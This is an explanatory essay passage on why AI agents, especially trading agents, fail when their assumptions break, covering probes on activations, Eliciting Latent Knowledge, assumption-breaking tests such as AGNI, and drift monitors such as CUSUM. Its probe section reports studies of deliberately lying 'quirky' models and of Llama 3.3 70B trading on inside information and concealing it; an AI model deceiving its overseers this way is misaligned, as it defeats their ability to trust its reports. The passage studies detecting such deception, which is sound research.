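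The orbit result depended on how the researchers set up the model. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins had made it hard for the model to learn which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training to stop small errors from building up. What the model learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. It represented the shape of the whole ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described orbits, when given 100 positions, and the gravitational force almost exactly when given two.

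Both models predict ordinary orbits, and the ellipse-fitting one is more accurate over long periods. Their predictions should differ if a collision knocks a planet off course. The ellipse-fitting model would still be using positions from the old orbit, while the force-based model would need only two positions from the new one. But every training orbit had the same strength of gravity, so both models would probably make wrong predictions if that changed.

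### What later models have shown

Large language models have seen far more varied data, but a gap remains between how well they predict and how well they use what they have learned. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems and ten values of the force in each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor.

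Results also depend on how structured the task is. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state of a simulated science laboratory with 73% accuracy after three examples, up from 57% without any. On a simulated shopping site, where pages can change in many more ways, the scores of models given examples levelled off in the mid-50s. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models were often much better than open models at using a structure they had inferred from a prompt, but did not fully solve the task.

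*EnigmaForge* (2026) tests models from late 2026 on worlds described in stories. A model has to recover the facts and take the right action, sometimes without being told the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 80 out of 100 when the problem was unstated, and stating it made no difference. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering facts but scored only 22 for solving unstated problems. Anyone who inferred its beliefs from its actions alone would have concluded that it knew much less than it did.

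### Reading a fact from activations

If a model knows something it does not act on, the evidence may be in its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a stated fact from them. To build one for "the price feed is live", a developer runs the agent on many examples for which the answer is known, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b:

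P(live) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the agent. For example, with two activations of 1.5 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the probe gives an 88% chance that the feed is live. Real probes use hundreds or thousands of activations. After fitting, the developer tests the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it.

A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but the agent may not use it. In the Manhattan experiment, a probe on the shortest-route model identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy, even though the model's performance collapsed when it met detours. Probes can also pick up something closely related to the fact they are meant to detect. Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force fairly well (an R² of about 0.9) even from the model that fitted ellipses,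 perhaps because an orbit's shape and a planet's position together determine the force.

The developer can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations so that the probe's output flips, for example by adding a multiple of w, and then letting the model continue. If the agent now acts as though the feed had stopped, it probably uses that representation. Equally large changes in random directions are a sensible comparison, because any big enough change may disrupt the agent.

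The classic example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained only on sequences of Othello moves for *Emergent World Representations* (2023). The researchers could use probes to read the position of the discs from its activations. When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game, so interventions can create situations that are absent from any record.

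Vafa and colleagues later tested two Othello models from that research, one trained on championship games and one on artificial games. Both had done well on probes and at making legal moves. When the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with others, the championship model failed immediately, while the other kept playing almost perfectly.

Researchers have since intervened in commercial language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal components that represented Texas with components for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If a developer could find a trading agent's representation of a central bank's promise, they could try the same intervention.

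### A reporter that says what people would conclude

Training a probe requires correct labels, which people can supply only when they know the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe the resulting problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may contain information about the theft, but its owners would see the picture and take it for the diamond.

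The owners want to train a "reporter", a program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They train it on cases they can judge. One possible reporter says what the system knows. Another works out what a person looking at the evidence would conclude, and says that. The lender's price feed would raise the same problem:

| Situation | Reporter that says what the agent knows | Reporter that says what a person would conclude |
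|---|---|---|
| The feed agrees with every exchange | The feed is right | The feed is right |
| The feed has gone blank | The feed has failed | The feed has failed |
| The feed keeps sending an outdated but plausible price, and the staff do not notice | The feed has failed | The feed is right |

People can label the first two situations correctly, but both reporters give the same answers in them, so training on such cases cannot favour either one. In the same way, data from one regime fit both "never" and "not under present conditions". If the third situation gets into the training data, it may make things worse, because people would label it "right" and training would penalise the reporter that answered truthfully.

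Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each they described a case in which it might fail. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so this does not imply that every probe in practice will learn to imitate human judgment. But a probe that does could repeat people's mistakes, and people are likely to be wrong during a regime break, as Venus's staff were for hours about their price feed.

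### Probes on unfamiliar data

Mallen and colleagues tested a simple version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answers from the models' activations. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

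That is encouraging, but the researchers had created the errors themselves and knew all the right answers. Other probes have failed on much smaller changes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that adding "not" to statements could make probes for truth fail.

Later work with a larger model had better results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes in quite different situations, including one in which the model traded on inside information and concealed it. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence.

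None of these studies tested a probe across a market break, where it could fail. Suppose prices in the training data moved every second while the feed was live and stood still when the feed failed. The probe may have learned to detect movement. It would then flag a quiet hour as a failure and miss a faulty feed that produced changing but wrong prices. The formula gives a confident-looking probability in either case because it doesn't measure how unusual the activations are. Richens and colleagues also note that a probe may need retraining if the agent or its environment changes.

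Developers should therefore divide their examples by regime instead of at random. A random split can put one minute of a crisis in the training set and another in the test set, so the probe is tested on examples very similar to those it was trained on. Developers could instead train a probe for whether buyers are present in the franc market on data from 2011 to 2014, then test it on data from 15 January 2015. If the probe fails, the agent's internals may still encode that the buyers have gone, and a new probe trained on data from that day might detect this. Developers would then need data from another break to test the new probe.

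## Tests that break an assumption on purpose

Market breaks are rare, so a developer may have to create one to see how an agent behaves in it. The developer picks something the agent relies on, makes it false in a test environment, and runs the agent again. Building such tests takes time, which is easier to justify if false assumptions cause many failures. Four studies from 2026 give figures for language-model agents, but the figures range from 1.4% to more than half because the studies measured such different things.

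### How often agents fail through false assumptions

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,132 runs in which agents used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A language model sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories, including "false assumption". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,967 individual mistakes, rather than whole runs, from programming and other computer tasks.

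*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks to see whether the agent had the information it needed when it took the action that went wrong. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests with unstated requirements.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failed runs labelled "false assumption" | On websites, 1.4% for GPT-5-mini and 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4; on databases, 7.5% for GPT-5-mini |
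| Rahman and colleagues | Mistakes in the two families that include false assumptions | 10.8% (reasoning) and 6.9% (tools and environment) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Failed runs in which the agent never obtained the information it needed | 26.7% of household tasks, 36.7% of app tasks |
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | Requests on which the best model missed at least one unstated requirement | 51.7% |

These numbers can't be averaged into one rate, mainly because the studies defined false assumptions differently. Under the scheme Wang and colleagues used, an agent that invents a database column has made a false assumption, but one that keeps using the old column names after someone changes them has had an "environment" failure. The second agent also relied on a hidden assumption, that the database would stay the same. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's total, but some were probably outages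 that no agent could have handled, so counting the whole category as false assumptions would overcount them.

In the household tasks, the number of failures that count depends heavily on the definition. In 8 of the 30 failures (27%), the agent never obtained the necessary information. In another 20, it had the information but acted against it, like the agents that saw a knife and then went looking for one. Counting both groups raises the share to 93%. The sample is also small, so 8 out of 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

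The exact category of a single mistake is hard to establish. Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort the same mistakes into 88 categories grouped in ten families. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was 0.66 for the family but only 0.30 for the category. The researchers therefore draw conclusions only about families, not about individual categories such as "false assumption".

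Counting mistakes also gives too little weight to those that cause others. If an agent wrongly assumes a program is installed and then issues five commands that fail, the count includes one environment mistake and five faulty actions. The researchers therefore recorded whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. About 70% of the mistakes in the two families that include assumptions were new, compared with 35% of faulty actions. Those two families account for about 18% of all mistakes but about 28% of the new ones (calculated from the published shares).

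The 51.7% figure comes from requests chosen for their difficulty. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a request only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one met every requirement. We can therefore infer little from the figure about how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary use.

The evidence that missing information causes failures is stronger than the evidence on how often it does. Jiang and colleagues added a second agent that stopped each action that would change something, looked up missing facts, and pointed out facts the main agent had overlooked. On the harder app tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6%.

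A count of failures leaves out every run that succeeded because a fragile assumption happened to hold, which is a more serious gap for anyone worried about regime breaks. The token lender's program would not have appeared in any of these tables until the day its price feed stopped.

### Starting from runs that succeeded

*When Successful Strategies Fail* starts with those successful runs. It tests terminal agents, which do their work by typing commands into a computer, and uses an automated procedure called AGNI to find and break what they relied on. In one task, an agent has to count the lines containing "ERROR", "WARNING" and "INFO" in a set of log files and save the totals. For a task like this, AGNI proceeds as follows:

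1. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, attempts the task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. A language model reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instructions did not promise. Here, the agents assumed that the logs used the common text encoding UTF-8.
3. A model proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how the computer responds.
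4. A model builds the changed environment and writes a solution that works in it. The logs now use another encoding, UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" finds nothing.
5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. It keeps the change only if the new solution passes and the old one fails.
6. GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts without being told about the change. At least one must succeed, every success must show the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt may cheat.

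If E is the original environment, E′ the changed one, S and S′ the old and new solutions, and G the program that marks the result, the central requirement is

G(S, E) = 1, G(S, E′) = 0, G(S′, E′) = 1

The instructions and scoring stay the same, so the task is still possible, but the agent can succeed only by changing its approach.

In the log task, the ordinary search returns zero for all three words, with no error message. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zeros as suspicious and repeated the search, but still concluded that the words weren't there. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding, and reported the correct totals of 4, 3 and 8.

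Seven models then attempted 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections, five times each. The results for the largest set, 140 pairs, were:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
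| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

On the other two collections, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Results on the original tasks did not reliably predict which model would do well on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek by five points before the changes and trailed it by twelve afterwards.

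The other models rarely avoided the changes, even though the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs. Agents encountered the changed part in at least 90.7% of runs on every collection, and at most 2.7% of runs succeeded by going around it. This suggests that many agents share the same assumptions, which would be a serious problem in a market.

### What the agents that adapted did differently

An agent can fail because it never works out what has changed, or because it knows and still can't cope. To separate the two, the researchers ran a third version of each task in the largest set, with the change stated in the instructions but no advice on how to handle it. The share of the lost performance that this restores is

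(P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

where each P is a success rate. It averaged 71.7% and was at least 59.2% for every model. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change during the task.

Noticing a change did not always lead to finding its cause. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something had changed in almost the same share of runs, 80.6% and 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its approach in 77.5%, while the figures for Grok-4.20 were 55.3% and 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated what had just failed. They also took less than one extra turn on a changed task, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 for the better models.

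In another task, the agents had to start a server, and the environment blocked the usual command for running it in the background. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the server's log, identified the blocked command, started the server without it, and checked that the server responded. In another run, it saw the same error but kept trying variations of the blocked command until the run failed.

Some agents never looked for evidence. In two runs of a task that required a login service, GPT-5.5 built the program without errors, but a changed setting prevented it from starting. In one run, the model launched the program, read the error and corrected the setting. In the other, it stopped after checking that the file existed.

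The failures that Rahman and colleagues studied suggest that this weakness is common. Agents usually noticed their first mistake only after an error message, and caught it unprompted in about one run in seven. Programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests led them to fix it. Agents doing other computer tasks usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but completed only 19%. A trading agent is closer to the second group, because a market gives it prices and profits but no error message when its reason for buying no longer holds.

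More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at the one below it.

These drops don't measure the damage an ordinary software update would do, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the old solution. It also discards changes under which GPT-5.5 fails all eight attempts, so the hardest breaks are missing and GPT-5.5 may look somewhat better than it should. The changes are in place when the run begins, so the agent's mistaken belief comes from training or habit, whereas a trader in a regime break has often watched the old relation hold for months and already holds a position based on it. A failed command usually delays a terminal agent by a few seconds, but a trade made on a false assumption may be impossible to reverse.

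### The same test for a trading agent

Most evaluations of trading agents lack such a test. A March 2026 survey found that most cover a single market regime, and that their results can reverse on re-evaluation.

Breaks can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A gains 1% in a calm month and loses 6% in a month with a break, while agent B gains 0.6% and loses 1%. Over twelve calm months, A earns 12.7% and B earns 7.4%. If two of the twelve months contain breaks, A loses 2.4% and B earns 4.1%. Neither agent has changed, and a longer test in calm conditions would only have increased A's lead.

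A developer could apply AGNI's steps to the token lender. The successful runs relied on a working price feed, so the test freezes that feed while a second one continues to report the true price. They also relied on the issuer's redemptions, so the test has the issuer suspend them. Finally, they relied on buyers, so the test removes nine-tenths of the waiting buy orders. In each case, the agent's instruction is still to lend and get the money back.

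The changed task may be only partly solvable, so a fair test compares the agent with what was still achievable. In January 2015, for example, no trader who had already bought euros against the franc could have avoided a loss once the Swiss floor ended. The version of the test in which someone tells the agent about the change provides a rough standard. Suppose the lender's agent loses $0.1 million in an ordinary month, $3 million when the feed freezes without notice, and $1 million when someone tells it about the freeze. Not knowing then accounts for $2 million of the extra $2.9 million, or 69%. Better detection could save that $2 million, but to reduce the rest, the lender would have to change its positions before the break.

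A tester can freeze a feed just by making a small change to a recording of it, but removing buyers requires a simulated market in which the agent's own sales move the price.

### Many agents, few independent decisions

Designers of simulated markets can change an asset's fundamental value, for example by cutting a company's future earnings halfway through the run. This tests whether agents notice that old prices no longer apply. It does not necessarily test whether they can withstand the effects of one another's trades, because the value would have fallen even if none of them had traded. A test of crowding has to keep the asset's value fixed and make many agents want to sell at once.

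A large number of participants does not guarantee a realistic crowd. The simulated market FARSIGHT has run stress tests with 400 agents. Suppose each of 400 agents holds $1 million of the same shares and has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that each one sells, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The number that sell has a variance of

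N · q(1 − q) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

On average, the agents sell $40 million. If they decide independently, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is $6 million, so they almost never sell as much as $100 million. If ρ is 0.25, the standard deviation is about $60 million, and a $100 million day is one standard deviation above average. The 400 agents then produce swings as large as those of four independent investors with $100 million each.

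Automated wealth management could create this kind of correlation if many savers' portfolios depended on the same language model. Even if the customers differed in age, income and tolerance for risk, and each portfolio passed its own test, the model could interpret a piece of bad news the same way for all of them. A developer who simulates customers with independent random behaviour has assumed that this correlation doesn't exist, but giving them all the same model and instructions may exaggerate the danger.

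### What the simulator assumes about prices

The result depends at least as much on the rule that turns orders into prices. In a simple version, each $1 million of sales lowers the price by λ per cent, and each 1% fall leads other agents to sell another $k million. If the first sale is $Q million and λk is below 1, the price falls in total by

λQ / (1 − λk) per cent

Suppose the first sale is $100 million and each 1% fall triggers another $10 million of selling. If λ, the percentage fall in price per $1 million sold, is 0.05, the price falls by 10% in total, but if λ is 0.08, it falls by 40%. A 60% increase in λ makes the fall four times as large, and at 0.1 or above the selling never stops. Two researchers who assume different values of λ could reach opposite conclusions about whether the market is safe, even with identical agents and the same shock.

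The formula also treats λ as fixed. In the 2010 Flash Crash, buyers disappeared while the price was falling, so each further sale moved the price more. A simulator with a fixed λ would not reproduce that effect, however sophisticated its agents were.

A developer can at least work backwards from a loss the fund can survive, as in a reverse stress test. If the fund can survive a fall of 25%, setting the formula equal to 25 gives a λ of about 0.071. The fund can then compare that number with how far its trades have moved prices on bad days. This tells the fund more than a single simulated crash would, because it identifies the assumption its survival depends on.

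### A shift that the language model survived

By contrast, a language-model agent in energy trading kept its performance after a shift that hurt a simple learning rule.

A simple rule could be slow to adjust when conditions change. Suppose the rule predicts tomorrow's electricity price from the average of the last 100 days. If the price has been €50 and jumps to €80, the average is still only €53 after ten days at the new level. A language model that reads the recent prices, or a report that a power station has closed, may adjust on the first day. General knowledge is an advantage here because the model can recognise a kind of event that the rule cannot represent.

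But that advantage depends on the shift being visible in something the agent reads. Otherwise the agent may miss it, as in the failed log search, where one of the strongest models available at the time accepted output that looked like an ordinary answer. A jump in prices is easy to see, but a change in how many other traders would sell after a fall may not show up in prices until they sell. A simple learning rule is also a weak competitor, and a rule that gave more weight to recent days would have recovered faster in the electricity example. The result is good evidence that language-model agents don't always depend on the old regime, but it doesn't show whether they would also cope with a withdrawal of buyers.

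### Breaking assumptions that nobody has imagined

The main objection to all these tests is that designers can break only the assumptions they think of. AGNI weakens this objection because it takes its list of assumptions from what agents did, so nobody has to guess in advance that text encoding matters. But a language model still has to recognise the assumption in the record of a run, and it could overlook one it shares.

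Practice with known breaks may help a model handle others. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, after training on 8,000 ordinary tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 56.9% of the original test tasks but only 11.1% of the changed ones. When the researchers replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions, it solved 56.2% of the original test tasks and 27.6% of the changed ones. The test tasks were new to the model, so it had learned more than a list of answers. On a harder collection, the score rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. AGNI also generated the changes for both training and testing, so neither result shows how the model would handle a kind of break that AGNI doesn't generate.

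A developer can rely less on imagination by altering every input mechanically. A test can reverse the sign of a price, for example, even if the developer can't think of a reason the price might become negative. If the lender's agent has four inputs, and the test can freeze, delay or delete each one, multiply it by ten, or reverse its sign, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes.

Someone has to decide what the right response would be. If Interactive Brokers had tested its software with a negative oil price in 2019, the feed would have discarded the price, and a tester who, like the code's developers, assumed that oil prices could not fall below zero would have recorded a pass. Mechanical changes are therefore most useful when the result goes to someone who knows the market, with a question such as "what should happen to our customers if this price is real?"

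The simulator also has hidden assumptions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe each test world in a text file, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the user's phone. In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's earphones, one each, to hear a podcast. The agent should combine the left and right channels and centre the balance so that both people hear everything. In the file, combining the channels also pauses the podcast, so an agent that doesn't restart it fails.

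Claude gave consistent results 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated the same actions. This consistency makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it doesn't establish that a real phone would pause the podcast. If the file is wrong about that, it will be wrong in every run, and agents trained on it will learn an unnecessary button press.

The best available check on a market simulator is to replay a past break that its designers did not use to set it up. They could choose the price rule using data from calm years and the losses of August 2007, then simulate the selling program of 6 May 2010. If the simulated price barely moves, the rule understates the effect of heavy selling, and an agent that passed tests in the simulator may have done so only because somebody was always willing to buy.

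## Watching assumptions in operation and acting when they fail

An agent that passed its tests because the simulated market always had buyers may later trade in a real market where buyers disappear. Its developers need a monitor, a program that checks whether an assumption still holds while the agent is running, and a fallback, the action the system takes when the monitor reports a failure. A monitor can check a stated assumption, or it can raise a statistical alarm when the pattern of the data changes, even if nobody knows why.

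### Checking a stated assumption

For the token lender, direct checks are short programs. One compares the feed's price with the price on an exchange and stops new loans if they differ by more than 2%. Another redeems a single token every hour to see whether a dollar arrives. A third adds up the waiting buy orders and compares them with the deposits the lender might have to sell. The temporal-logic contracts for language-model agents work the same way, except that they check the order and content of an agent's actions.

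Comparing prices would have exposed Venus's stuck feed, and a program could have stopped the lending within minutes instead of hours.

Every check depends on further assumptions. Comparing two price feeds won't reveal an error if both copy the same exchange, and redeeming one token doesn't show that the issuer would redeem a million. When some assumptions fail, the loss follows immediately. A program that checked whether a euro still cost at least 1.20 Swiss francs would have found no problem until 15 January 2015, and by the time it did, the price would already have been far lower.

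### An alarm for changes that nobody named

A developer who can't say what might go wrong can still monitor a number that would suffer if something did, such as the agent's daily return. The statistician E. S. Page published a standard method for this in 1954, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". To detect a fall in returns, it calculates

zₜ = (xₜ − μ) / σ

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. Here xₜ is today's return, μ and σ are the usual mean and standard deviation, and zₜ is how many standard deviations today's return is above the mean. A bad day raises the total. The allowance k comes off every day, so ordinary variation does not build up. The total can't go below zero, so a good year does not earn credit that would hide later losses.

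The best allowance is half the fall that the developer wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a fall of one standard deviation in the average return. If the developer knows the distribution both before and after the change, no method with the same frequency of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*).

CUSUM helps most when a change is small and lasting. Suppose daily returns are independent and normally distributed, and their average falls by one standard deviation. An alarm that goes off only when one day's return is at least three standard deviations below the old average would take 44 days on average to detect the fall, and would give a false alarm about every 740 days. By a standard approximation, CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 would detect it in about 10 days and give a false alarm about every 940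 days.

### The alarm in August 2007

The share-trading strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated to study the quant losses returned 0.15% a day on average in 2006, with a standard deviation of 0.52%. A fund could have used these figures to set up CUSUM, again with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. If the total starts at zero on 30 July, it develops as follows:

| Day in August 2007 | Return | z | CUSUM total |
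|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 2 | −0.30% | −0.87 | 0.37 |
| Friday 3 | −0.02% | −0.33 | 0.19 |
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +0.67 | 0 |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −2.52 | 2.02 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −5.73 | 7.25 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −5.79 | 12.54 |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +11.10 | 0.94 |

The alarm sounds after Wednesday's close. A lower threshold would have given an earlier warning, but at the price of many more false alarms:

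| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a fall of one standard deviation | Alarm in August 2007 | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 trading days | 4 days | After Tuesday 7 | 1.16% |
| 5 | 940 trading days (almost 4 years) | 10 days | After Wednesday 8 | 3.99% |
| 8 | 19,000 trading days (76 years) | 16 days | After Thursday 9 | 6.85% |

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. A cautious developer might therefore choose a threshold of 8, but in August 2007 the alarm would then have sounded at the worst moment to sell.

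The false-alarm figures also assume that returns follow a normal distribution with the 2006 mean and standard deviation. In 2000 the strategy earned more on average than in 2006, but its standard deviation was 1.68%, more than three times the 2006 figure. A monitor with the 2006 settings would have raised alarms constantly during that profitable year.

Wednesday's alarm correctly signaled that something unusual was happening, but it did not show whether the fund should leave. Leaving at once would have fixed the loss at 3.99%, while staying until Friday's close would have reduced it to 0.93%. Even 3.99% is optimistic, because the fund would have learned Wednesday's return only after the market closed and would have had to trade on Thursday, alongside many other funds cutting their positions.

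Leverage makes the decision harder. At 8:1 leverage, a fund that started Tuesday with $100 had $84.56 when the alarm sounded. It had $92.62 on Friday if it stayed, but only $74.89 if its lenders forced it out on Thursday evening. Even if the fund had known Friday's rebound was coming, staying was the better bet only if the chance of being forced out was below about 45%.

The fund can't tell from the total of 7.25 whether it is seeing forced selling, which ends, or a strategy that has permanently stopped working. It needs other evidence, such as whether similar strategies are losing money at the same time and whether its lenders will keep its credit open.

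### Bounding false alarms with weaker assumptions

Developers often don't know the distribution of an agent's returns, so they can't trust the false-alarm figures for CUSUM. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal test martingales, which work for any distribution. They require only that the data be exchangeable, meaning every order of the same observations is equally likely.

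Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the data are not exchangeable. Each day's return gets a rank p between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of returns so far that were lower. If the order does not matter, every rank is equally likely. A gambler who expects bad days can then multiply the money by 1.5 − p. A return in the lowest tenth (p = 0.1) multiplies it by 1.4, and one near the top (p = 0.9) multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is 1, so the game is fair as long as nothing changes. By a result called Ville's inequality,

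P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. Fourteen days in a row at p = 0.1 would turn $1 into $111 and set off the alarm.

This version would have been too slow for August 2007. The gambler's money can multiply by at most 1.5 each day, so it takes at least 12 days to get from $1 to $100. The ranks also don't show how far a return fell below the previous worst. Betting more heavily on very low ranks would raise the alarm sooner, but the gambler would then lose money on most ordinary days.

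Vovk and colleagues tested the method by training programs to predict the quality of white wines and then switching to red. The delay before the alarm depended heavily on what they ranked. With one program, ranking the errors with their sign gave a median delay of 70 wines, but ignoring the sign raised it to 222. Ranking how far each wine's measurements were from those in the training data took only 29 wines. However, that version can also raise an alarm when the predictions are still good, which may lead to unnecessary retraining.

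In some runs the gambler's money eventually stopped growing because red wines had become normal. A gambler can also lose almost everything during a long quiet period and then be slow to win it back. Vovk and colleagues therefore adapted CUSUM to compare the gambler's money with its earlier low points.

E-detectors, which Shin and colleagues introduced, extend the idea to other assumptions about normal conditions. In a common version, a new gambler arrives each day with $1, and everyone makes the same bet. If M is their total money and L the day's multiplier, then

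Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

As long as nothing has changed, L averages at most 1 whatever happened before, so the gamblers can't expect to have more than they brought. For an alarm at any time τ, this means that

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

If the alarm sounds when M reaches $1,000, the left side is at least 1,000, so the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. This holds even if the observations depend on one another and their distribution drifts within the limits that count as normal.

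Shin and colleagues demonstrated this on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no game would end with a margin of more than 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. They set the threshold so that false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

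The limit of 80 points is itself an assumption about the world. It is safe in basketball, but someone applying the method to oil prices might have set zero as the lowest possible price.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) reduces the delay in detecting a change by repeatedly restarting the bets. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) covers cases where the developer cannot say in advance which distributions count as normal.

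### When the monitor's own assumption fails

A monitor with a mathematical guarantee can still give constant false alarms if the guarantee's conditions don't hold. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that forecast 96 steps ahead and learn from their errors. A test martingale used the same errors to detect trouble. Its guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, but they aren't, because consecutive forecasts share 95 steps and so have closely related errors.

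In a simulation where nothing changed, the monitor's guarantee allowed an average of at most 3 false alarms in 60 runs. The monitor gave 2 or 3 when every forecast had fresh data, but 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee in the simplest case, though not for a program that was still learning. A fund could make the same mistake by calculating its 20-day return every day, since neighbouring values share 19 days.

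Han and colleagues also found that learning can hide a lasting change. The learning program adapted within 96 steps, so its errors returned to normal, while the errors of the original, frozen program stayed high. A developer should therefore keep a frozen copy running and monitor its errors too. When the learning program received only the feedback that would be available in real use, it also forecast less accurately than the frozen one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

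### Early warnings in seven crypto crashes

CUSUM and related methods detect a change after it has started, but some researchers hope to predict changes beforehand. A system that is losing stability often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its swings get larger (rising variance) and each value resembles the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation).

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) looked for these signals before seven crashes in Bitcoin perpetual futures between May 2022 and October 2025. It used prices at one-minute intervals and measures of borrowing and trading at five-minute intervals. Because the result could depend on how the data were smoothed, it repeated each test with 39 combinations of settings.

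The original hypothesis came from the crash of 10 October 2025. Before the crash, autocorrelation rose in only 4 of 39 combinations for the price, but in 23 for the total value of open positions and 29 for the ratio of trades started by buyers to trades started by sellers. This suggested that the warning was in borrowing and order flow. The crash of August 2024 showed the reverse, with 28 for the price, 3 for open positions and 1 for the ratio.

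The table shows the share of combinations in which autocorrelation rose significantly before each crash.

| Crash | Price | Open positions | Buyer–seller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 (LUNA) | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022 (collapse of the exchange FTX) | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 (tariff news) | 3% | 10% | 26% |
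| April 2025 (tariffs) | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 (tariff news) | 10% | 59% | 74% |

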